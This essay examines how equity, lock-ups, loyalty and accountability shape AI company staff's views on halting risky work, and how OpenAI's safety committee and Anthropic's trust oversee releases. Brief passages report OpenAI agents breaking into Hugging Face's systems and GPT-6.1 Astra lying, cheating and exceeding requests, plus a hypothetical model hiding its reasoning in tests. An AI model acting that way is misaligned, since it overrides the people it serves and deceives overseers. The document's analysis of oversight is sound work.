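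Suppose an accident would cut the value of an employee's shares by 60 per cent, and halting the work would cut it by 20 per cent. A halt is then better for the shares only if the chance of an accident from continuing is above 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 33 per cent. Counting losses to outsiders too, an accident would cost 10.6 times the company's value, so a halt is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2 ÷ 10.6, or about 1.9 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, a halt is therefore much better for the world but worse for every shareholder.

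E cancels out of the shareholder's sum. On money alone, someone with $10,000 in shares has the same threshold as someone with $100 million. The size of the holding matters once the employee also has a conscience. Let M be the value, in dollars, that the employee places on preventing the accident, apart from its effect on the shares. The employee favours a halt if

p(0.6E + M) > 0.2E

If M is $5 million, the thresholds are:

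| Value of shares | Employee favours a halt if the chance of an accident is above |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1.9 per cent |
| $1 million | 3.6 per cent |
| $10 million | 18 per cent |
| $44 million | 28 per cent |
| $100 million | 31 per cent |

All five employees care equally about the accident, but the richer ones accept far more risk to other people. An employee's threshold matches the public's only if the value they place on preventing the accident (M) is ten times the value of their shares (E). Someone with $44 million in shares would have to value preventing the accident at $440 million.

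The formula omits the benefits of AI to outsiders, so almost any halt looks worthwhile to an employee without shares. It also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. A person with $100 million may hardly notice losing $20 million and might set M much higher than a colleague with $1 million would, in which case the table exaggerates the difference between them. Finally, the formula assumes that each employee's choice alone determines the outcome. One signature among 700 rarely changes the result, so an employee can often follow their conscience with little expected loss in share value.

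More importantly, the formula takes p as given, but owning shares may also affect an employee's estimate of it. Evidence about a new model is usually ambiguous, and an engineer with a fortune at stake may find it easier to believe that the chance of an accident is 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent. She would then oppose the halt while sincerely thinking that money had not influenced her.

### What Anthropic's staff own

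Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. When the offering closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. At that price, employees' stock options and restricted stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set period.

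Dividing the total by 5,300 employees gives about $44 million each, but this average is a poor guide to what any one person holds. It is before tax and before the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options, and it excludes shares they already own outright. The company's prospectus doesn't give the distribution. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites model-based estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. If those are roughly right, around half the workforce would have a threshold above 18 per cent in the example, even if they valued following their conscience at $5 million.

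More than a third of the total, about $85 billion, consists of restricted stock units that had not vested when trading began. That averages $16 million per employee, which gives staff a strong reason to stay and to protect the share price.

Options can distort a decision more than shares do. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at $70 when the price is $83. If a halt cut the price by 20 per cent, to $66.40, exercising the option would be worth nothing, and an accident could not make it worth less. On money alone, that employee would not favour a halt, no matter how likely an accident was. Anthropic's staff, however, can exercise their options at an average of $2.91, so far below the market price that the options gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

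### When staff can sell

Selling shares reduces the conflict of interest, but Anthropic's staff can sell only gradually because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. In the example, an employee with $10 million in shares who sold the first 10 per cent would lower her threshold only from 18 to 17 per cent. Selling the next 35 per cent as well would lower it to 13 per cent.

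MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Nobody outside the company knows yet how many they sold. Lock-ups on four more blocks of up to 353 million shares each, which include other investors' shares, expire on 15 December and on three dates in January and February. Another 1.7 billion shares can be sold just after the annual results, and the releases continue for about a year.

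This timetable gives staff a reason to care about when a halt happens. For an employee with $10 million in shares, a 20 per cent fall just before the annual results would cut the value of the shares she was about to sell by $700,000. Insider-trading law forbids her to sell on the basis of a serious danger that the company has not disclosed, which should stop her from profiting from what she knows. But the law also gives her a reason not to run a test whose result could prevent her from selling.

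Share prices also move a lot for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's fell from $97.17 at the end of its first day to $88.30 at the end of its second, a loss of about $4.7 million per employee on the same crude average. Staff used to such swings might be less frightened by what a halt would cost them, or they might equally become preoccupied with the price.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that newly rich staff will leave. Someone with several million dollars can afford to resign over a matter of conscience, which may make staff harder for the company to overrule. But they may also quit for unrelated reasons, and those most worried about safety may be among the first to go.

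### OpenAI's staff

OpenAI is still a private company, so its staff depend on it to arrange share sales. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, a much larger sale than the one the November 2023 crisis had put at risk. Stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee, so many people at OpenAI must have holdings in the millions. But sales happen only every year or so, which leaves employees exposed to changes in the company's value for long periods.

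Shares can also give a company power over people who leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in 2026.

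Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some people will act against a very large financial interest. But their cases are poor evidence about their colleagues, because the employees who stayed or kept quiet for the money did not make the news.

### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. According to Fore, each co-founder's shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the offering price, so the gifts could exceed $100 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the seven sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the offering, less than 2 per cent of their combined stake. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep the controlling vote, so the pledged gifts would not weaken their control.

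A pledge reduces the money a founder can spend on himself, but not necessarily the conflict of interest. The remaining 20 per cent would still be worth about $4 billion. A donor who expects the rest to pay for medicines or AI safety research also has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and he may find that reason easier to defend than greed. If he cares about the charity's money as much as his own, E in the formula stays the same.

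Matching schemes can increase this effect. An Anthropic employee has said publicly that the company gives $3 for every $1 that earlier employees donate, on up to half their equity, and $1 for every $1 that later employees donate, on up to a quarter. With a three-to-one match, a 20 per cent fall in the value of a $1 million gift means the charity receives $800,000 less. The same employee argued that his or her pledge made little difference, because colleagues' much larger donations would go to similar causes anyway. That is probably true, but it means an employee who gave up every share might still have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

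### Loyalty without money

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that loyal members are slower to leave an organisation and therefore more likely to try to change it from inside. In a dispute about safety, loyal employees may spend months pressing their managers to fix a problem that would have made others resign. But loyalty can also lead employees to oppose a safety measure, even if they own no shares.

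Employees' loyalty may be attachment to a particular leader. If a board dismissed a popular chief executive for hiding a failed test, some staff would take his side before looking at the test. The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff cannot show how strong this attachment is, because the signatories also had money at stake.

Loyalty to colleagues is a less obvious influence than shares and probably a more common one. A researcher who reports a dangerous result may end a project that her friends have worked on for a year. One Anthropic employee who holds equity has argued that friends, a prestigious job and the fear of hurting people's feelings distort the employee's judgement much more than money does. A critic replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee could well be right about friendship and still underestimate the effect of the shares, because an awkward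 conversation at lunch is easier to notice than a slight reluctance to believe bad news.

Employees may also believe that their own company is the safest, and that if it stops, a more reckless competitor will get ahead. Let q be the extra chance that a halt causes an accident of the same kind at a competitor. The condition for favouring a halt then becomes

0.6pE + (p − q)M > 0.2E

For an employee with no shares, E is zero, so whether she supports a halt depends only on how p compares with q. If she thinks her own company has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident and a halt would raise the chance of one at a competitor by 8 percentage points, she will oppose the halt. The more she cares about preventing accidents (the larger M is), the more strongly she will oppose it.

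Her reasoning is sound if her figures are right. But employees know much less about a competitor's precautions than about their own company's, and they hear about them mostly from people who chose not to work there. Staff at several companies can each believe theirs is the safest, though at most one group is correct. Coxon describes people at Anthropic assuming no other company would act responsibly, which suggests that this belief can strongly influence staff even at a company that takes the danger seriously.

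Loyalty to a company's mission can also lead employees to oppose its leaders. People who joined because the company promised to be careful may turn against leaders who break that promise. It therefore matters a great deal whether employees are loyal to the mission or to the people who run the company.

### Donations against the president's side

OpenAI employees have used their own money to oppose their leaders' politics. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. OpenAI leader Greg Brockman, who had funded the super PAC Leading the Future, wanted Bores to lose his June 2026 primary. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the OpenAI employees who donated most nevertheless gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

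These donors evidently did not take their politics from OpenAI's president, and they gave money to support rules that might reduce the value of their own shares. This is good evidence that equity and loyalty do not determine what employees want, but weaker evidence of what they would do about a halt. For someone with $10 million in shares, a $100,000 donation is 1 per cent of the holding, while the halt in the example would cost 20 per cent. A law also binds competitors, so OpenAI would fall less far behind by obeying it than by stopping alone. The largest donors are also a small and unusually political part of the workforce.

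Pho and Waldron found that Anthropic's staff and executives supported the same side. The staff may have been following their leaders, or they may have joined Anthropic because they already shared its views on regulation. Their donations are weaker evidence about their independence than the OpenAI donations are, because no one at Anthropic had to defy an executive to donate.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

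American auditors may not own shares in the companies whose accounts they check. Some people concerned about AI safety want a similar rule for risk evaluators, the staff who test models and advise on whether they are safe to build or release. AI companies generally pay evaluators partly in equity, like other staff, so an evaluator who reports a danger may lose a great deal of money. Paying evaluators only in cash would remove that penalty and make it easier for outsiders to trust them when they report that a model is safe.

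Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, favours paying evaluators in cash rather than shares because he does not think that all of them are immune to the effect of money on their judgement. The strongest objection, in his view, is that a warning is more credible if it goes against the interests of the person who gives it. An evaluator with shares can tell colleagues that a halt will hurt her as much as them, and they are more likely to accept the decision from one of their own than from someone they associate with a rival "AI safety" tribe.

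The worked example helps to show why he might be right that equity makes a warning both more convincing and less likely. Suppose two evaluators, each with an M of $5 million, recommend a halt only when they favour one. If the evaluator with $10 million in shares recommends a halt, she must put the chance of an accident above 18 per cent. If the evaluator with $1 million does so, he need only put it above 3.6 per cent, so her recommendation is more alarming. But if both think the chance is 10 per cent, he will recommend a halt and she won't, although the risk is about five times what would justify a halt for the public.

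Some critics of Greenblatt's objection say that an evaluator's sacrifice should not matter, because a well-run company would decide beforehand what to do at each level of risk and then act on her estimate. Greenblatt agrees with this as an ideal but doubts that AI companies work that way, and he thinks that even a good company would find it somewhat tricky to choose the right responses in advance.

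People inside a company know that a halt would lower the value of its shares, so they give extra weight to a warning from a shareholder. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is in the company's interest, and many suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, so they have more reason to trust an evaluator who has no shares.

The richest companies could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. If Anthropic paid 100 evaluators $1.3 million each a year in cash, roughly its average for all staff, the cost would be $130 million, or about 2 per cent of what it now spends on pay. A harder problem is that cash cannot match the gains from shares in a fast-growing company. A researcher who cares about both safety and money might therefore choose to build models instead of testing them, and the quality of evaluation might fall as a result. Companies could offer evaluators higher salaries,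 but nobody knows in advance how much would be enough.

Changing evaluators' pay also doesn't change the incentives of the people who receive their reports, so an evaluator with no shares may have to persuade an executive with billions of dollars in stock. One suggestion is to stop giving any technical or policy staff profit-related equity, which would remove more of the bias but cost far more. Another is equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, though someone would have to judge when that had happened. A third is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then award a huge prize. Few people could afford to wait, and a warning that prevented an accident might never be proved right.

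Paying an evaluator in cash instead of shares does not make her independent. Someone who earns $1.3 million a year has a strong reason not to annoy her employer, and most of her friends at work would still own shares.

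## To whom employees answer

A company can dismiss a risk evaluator for careless reports, but it is much less clear what anyone could do about 700 employees who together pushed their board into a bad decision.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that people now use "accountability" for almost any virtue in government, so that the word resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or body whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever judges that conduct, such as a parliament, a court or a manager. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify the conduct, the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences. A minister who must appear before parliament after a policy fails is accountable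 even if parliament lets the matter drop, because parliament could have imposed consequences.

Under this definition, openness alone does not make an employee accountable. She can post her reasons online without anyone in particular having the job of questioning her or deciding whether she was right. Consulting people before a decision is not enough either, because accountability comes afterwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places accountability after the decision, but allows that a forum may watch the actor throughout. It quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that holding someone to account starts with establishing the facts and deciding who caused what.

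### Delegated power and power over others

Bovens's definition does not specify who the forum should be. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe a delegation model, in which people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, and a participation model, in which they answer to those affected by their decisions. World Bank officials tend to think in terms of delegation. They answer to their superiors and to the states that created the bank, and they wonder whom campaign groups answer to. The campaigners reply that the bank does not answer to the poor people whose lives its policies change.

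A board and its staff could have the same argument. The directors can say that a charter gave them their power and that nobody appointed the staff. The staff can reply that the board's decisions affect thousands of careers, and perhaps everyone else, and that hardly any of those affected chose the directors. Each side is right under one of the models, but neither point makes the staff accountable.

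Employees answer to their managers for the tasks their company delegates to them. An engineer who botches a safety test has to explain herself. But nobody delegated a veto over the board to her. She shares in one only because she and her colleagues are hard to replace, so nobody granted it who could take it back. On the participation model, she should answer to the public, to customers and to any colleague who opposed the threat, but none of them can hold her to account.

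Grant and Keohane warn against assuming that accountability matters only where someone has delegated power. Most of the people affected by multinational companies and campaign groups never authorised their influence, and observers who think only about delegation can overlook how little these organisations answer to anyone. The accountability of employees who hold a veto is easy to overlook for the same reason.

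Staff who appeal to the company's mission might see themselves as trustees of that mission. Grant and Keohane allow trustees considerable discretion, even to defy popular opinion. But a trustee must be able to show that a decision was within the powers of the office and served its purposes. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could argue that they were serving the mission. But they held no office that gave them power over the board, so no one had set limits on what they could do in the mission's name.

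### Testing the 2023 letter

OpenAI's staff gave reasons when they threatened to leave in November 2023, but no rule required any of the 747 signatories to explain or discuss their letter.

Journalists could question the signatories, and the directors could argue with them, though the directors had less than two days to do so before Altman returned. Sutskever and Murati, who both signed, later had to answer questions under oath in a lawsuit about something else. Lawyers wanted their testimony mainly because Sutskever had been a director and Murati an executive.

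The OpenAI employees' letter listed names and demands, but not who drafted it, who chose the two board candidates, or who signed reluctantly. Some of the private messages behind it became public only through Musk's lawsuit. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the directors' decision, but OpenAI has published no comparable review of how the employees reached theirs.

Managers can dismiss one employee, but they can hardly dismiss a whole workforce that is threatening to leave, because that would cause the loss they want to avoid. Dismissal therefore becomes a weaker sanction as more employees join the threat. At OpenAI in 2023, any discipline for the signatories would also have had to come from Altman's management, and the signatories had just helped Altman get his job back.

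If his return turns out to be a mistake, the signatories' shares may lose some value, but most of the harm will fall on other people. The same would be true if staff stopped the company from halting the model and it then injured someone. The victims could try to sue the company, but they would have little hope of recovering anything from an engineer who had only threatened to resign.

Even a forum with the power to punish would have trouble deciding whom to blame. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways round it. A forum can blame the organisation as a whole, its head, every member equally, or each member in proportion to what they did. The first two are hard to apply to a group of signatories, which has no legal existence and usually no official head. Blaming everyone equally would treat a recruit who signed 740th like the people who wrote the demands, and Bovens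 thinks collective blame suits only special cases such as a small cabinet. Proportionate blame is fairest, but someone must find out who did what.

### Signed, anonymous and private pressure

Employees are easiest to hold accountable when they sign a letter, because anyone can see who made the demand, ask them about it and remember it later. But a signed letter also exposes people to the kind of pressure to sign that some of OpenAI's staff described.

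An anonymous letter protects people from that pressure and from retaliation, but nobody can question the signatories or check whether they know anything about the subject. It is also a weaker threat, because a board that hears from 300 unnamed employees cannot tell whether they include its best researchers. A trusted outsider could at least confirm that the signatories work at the company.

Anonymity is easier to justify when staff supply evidence than when they make demands. If unnamed employees report that a model hid its reasoning during a test, a director can have someone repeat the test, and it hardly matters who spoke up. Directors can't check a demand for the chief executive's resignation that way, so they need to know who wants it and why.

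Private pressure from a few leading researchers may be the most powerful kind, and it leaves the least evidence. *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* (Victor and Efrati) cites several unnamed people as saying that those who resigned with Pachocki on the night of Altman's dismissal included Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated potential risks. An outsider could reasonably have wondered whether Madry left in protest against the board or because of some danger.

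A resignation is at least visible, but if the three had stayed and privately told a director what it would take to keep them, the public might never have learned that anyone had made a demand. Dividing the blame among three people would be fairly simple, but only for someone who knew what they had done.

### The complaint in Washington

Governments have a practical reason to care who can undo an AI company's decisions. Curi reported in October 2026 that some policymakers were frustrated that AI companies opposed regulation at some points and supported it at others. A source close to the administration told her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led in driving policy. Curi also wrote that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and that any agreement the companies make with the government or each other will have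 to satisfy their top scientists.

People who disagree with the administration about AI should still take this complaint seriously. If Altman signs an agreement and OpenAI breaks it, the government knows whom to blame. But it has no agreement with the few dozen researchers who might make him abandon it, and may not know who they are. The problem would be just as serious for an international agreement to slow AI development, which many of these researchers want.

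The evidence that researchers have made policy unpredictable is thin, because it comes from unnamed people who may just have disliked the policy OpenAI settled on. A White House official gave Curi the opposite view, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to a safety accord it had just signed with the president. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The accord shows that OpenAI's leaders could still make a public commitment, but researchers had little reason to object to a promise of better safeguards, so leaders might still be unable to keep a commitment their researchers hated.

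A change of position may also be a sensible response to events. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and it would have been more surprising if the company had not changed its views on regulation.

### Replies on the staff's behalf

A person can suffer for a decision without being accountable for it. This weakens one defence of employee power, which is that staff already risk their jobs and reputations, even though some, like Kokotajlo, have risked a great deal. Grant and Keohane argue that accountability requires both sides to recognise the standards and each other's authority, so they do not count one state's use of force against another as accountability, even if politicians describe it that way. By the same reasoning, an executive who punishes a researcher for an accurate warning has not held her to account for her judgement. The risk may also be small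 for 700 people who leave together for jobs that are waiting for them.

Staff also face courts and public criticism. A court can hold an employee liable for stealing secrets, but it has no standard for deciding whether a threat to resign was wise. Bovens describes disciplinary tribunals that try to establish whether an individual doctor met the profession's standards, but AI researchers have no such body. People can also be criticized publicly for legal conduct. Grant and Keohane give the example of Nike, which activists attacked in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops, although it had not necessarily broken any law. A famous scientist may fear such criticism, but when it is directed at 747 people at once, each of them can ignore it more easily. Their next employer may even welcome a decision that damaged a competitor.

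Another reply is that people who can only refuse need less supervision than people who can give orders. Grant and Keohane lend this some support by classing the American president's veto as one of the constitution's checks and balances, which prevent abuses by requiring several institutions to agree before anyone acts. Impeachment, by contrast, is a mechanism of accountability because it judges conduct afterwards. A check can therefore be useful even when whoever exercises it seldom has to explain their decisions. But the president can also be impeached, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote, while nobody has equivalent powers over a workforce.

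Refusing can also do harm, for instance when staff block an update that would fix a dangerous fault. The reply works very well for an engineer who declines a task and fairly well for staff who hold up a release. It doesn't work for staff who make a board restart training or reinstate a chief executive, because they are giving orders.

Staff can also point out that the people they are resisting may be no more accountable than they are. If a board answers to nobody in practice, overruling it loses little accountability and may add some. Bovens includes a veto among the consequences that a forum can impose on an actor, so the staff could be the forum and the board the actor. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff judged the directors and imposed a consequence on them. The staff skipped most of the questioning that should come between an explanation and a judgement, though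 the directors had given them very little explanation to question. But staff who hold a board to account may still not answer to anyone themselves.

Voters don't answer to anyone either. Bovens describes a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and members of parliament to the electorate, where the chain ends. A secret ballot prevents anyone from making voters explain themselves. A defender of the employee veto could ask why employees should have to meet a higher standard if this is acceptable in a democracy. They should because an electorate includes most of the people who will live with its choice, while a workforce that decides how much danger to accept is choosing mostly for people outside the company.

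### The dismissals of October 2026

Each employee answers to a manager, even if the workforce as a whole may answer to no one. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. The press identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. A spokesperson said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

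OpenAI later told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which implies that some of it did concern that work (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made when they left. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled or how.

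The two researchers, Korbak and Balesni, give a different account. Both had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account of a meeting where the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, that nobody put that reason in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.

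Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and they mention rumours about a board-level memo that nobody at the company had raised with them.

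Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks before, and Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", though he added that he was glad to be allowed to say so. That makes retaliation possible. But if OpenAI had simply wanted to punish people who favoured slower development, it could have picked from hundreds of signatories of the "pacing the frontier" petition. Companies also have good reasons to protect sensitive information, and employers often say little about dismissals, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way.

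The researchers concede that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work itself. An employee could easily have broken an unclear rule in good faith or been held to a rule applied after the fact. Similar uncertainty arose in 2024, when OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking after an internal investigation. According to Silicon UK, it was unclear what information the company accused them of leaking.

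Whatever OpenAI's motive in 2026, its managers investigated the three researchers, judged them and imposed the penalty, although part of the researchers' work was to help outsiders examine the company's failures. OpenAI was entitled to act if the researchers broke the rules, but its managers had the power to dismiss them even if they did not. Dismissal is the main sanction that staff face, and the managers who can impose it are often the people staff would be trying to check.

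Managers are therefore more likely to use it against employees who oppose them than against those who support them. Employees who help executives defeat a cautious board have little to fear from those executives, no matter how much danger the employees create for everyone else.

The dismissals may also deter people who have done nothing wrong. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak and could only guess what was now allowed. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but even if the company was right to dismiss all three, a cautious employee would find it hard to follow a rule that the company had not explained.

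The three sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, hoping that someone responsible for oversight would examine what management had done. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Their letter publicly raised questions about the dismissals but did not oblige Altman to answer them.

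## Boards, nonprofit control and trusts as alternatives

The Safety and Security Committee, to which the three dismissed researchers sent their letter, can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. If bodies like it did their job, staff would have less reason to threaten to resign. Whether they are a better check than staff depends on what each group can stop, what it knows, what it stands to gain, who it answers to, and whether it has ever used its power.

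### The OpenAI Foundation

As a nonprofit, OpenAI found it hard to raise capital and to pay staff in equity, according to Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed for Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object, on conditions, most of which are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

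*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake in the new company at 26 per cent. A shareholder with that stake can normally be outvoted, so the Foundation's control depends on a separate class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

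The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests. A director who followed this rule would accept far less risk to the public than a shareholder would.

The Foundation still has a financial interest in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that called the restructuring a major loss for the public, values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. A halt that cut OpenAI's value by 20 per cent would leave the Foundation with about $40 billion less for medical research and its other causes. A director could sincerely regard those grants as part of the mission, and so consider the share price when deciding whether to support a halt.

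A more obvious weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Both states gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, a condition also listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had not named the second when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, but the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later that month. Christiano attends the company's board meetings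 as a non-voting observer.

### The committee's power to halt a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, can overrule a decision to release a model. It may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. It cannot order a release that executives do not want, so its power is close to a stop-only right.

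It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. Under the agreement, the committee oversees safety in development and deployment and gets an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. But OpenAI has not published the contract that grants this right or explained which actions it covers. A veto over releases alone could not have stopped the models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in internal testing.

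The best evidence that the committee has any effect comes from Kolter, who testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. But he did not give enough detail for outsiders to tell how dangerous the models were or how much the delays cost, and a company will more readily accept a delay that costs it little.

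The committee probably knows much less than the people who run the tests. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as the board, but that helps only if executives keep the board informed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests on 27 June but advised that nobody needed to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the break-in.

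The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Not For Private Gain is hardly a neutral source, and the committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced. But Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of the nonprofit, because its committee can veto the company's releases on safety grounds.

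The Foundation could get that help from the company, which must give it reasonable access to employees and technology without charge. If the two disagree about how much access the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on borrowing a team of safety researchers.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the company's tests found high levels of deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026,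 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Nobody has publicly established which person or body decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release. Ray and Gangwar attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, as does Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Jain explained the decision, but the Preparedness Framework does not give the head of safety systems final authority. Most likely Altman or someone he designated cancelled the release after seeing the test results, as the ordinary process intends.

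The Safety and Security Committee may have asked for the cancellation, but the cancellation cannot be one of the two delays Kolter described, because he testified more than four months before it. The committee could also have influenced the decision without meeting, since an executive who expects a veto has a good reason to cancel first. The staff could have had a similar influence. OpenAI's researchers found the deception, and executives may have worried about how they would react to a release, but there is no public evidence that anyone threatened to leave over this model.

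OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training that summer, after the Hugging Face incident, and a longer pause for some larger runs, the biggest of which restarted on 28 August. OpenAI describes the pauses as its own, which would fit a decision by executives, the board or the committee. Whoever ordered them, staff evidently did not force OpenAI to restart within days, so its leaders can halt important work for at least a few weeks without losing their workforce.

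### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill a gap in the law on public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors put the public's interests ahead of higher returns, but that nothing makes them answer to the public or gives them an incentive to put its interests first. The company therefore let the Trust's members, who have no financial stake in it, choose most of the board.

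Anthropic's trust has places for five trustees. Its special class of stock has no economic value but lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees receive pay only for their time and choose their own successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic confirmed when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them.

The trustees cannot directly forbid a release. If they thought a model was too dangerous and the board disagreed, they would have to remove some of the directors they had chosen, find replacements who would order a halt, and rely on executives to carry it out. Executives could release the model in the meantime. OpenAI's committee can act much faster, but the trust's power is broader, because a board can stop training or dismiss the chief executive as well as block a release.

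Anthropic's ordinary procedure for releases is also less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on such decisions. The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), but that would not help them with a release that never reached the board.

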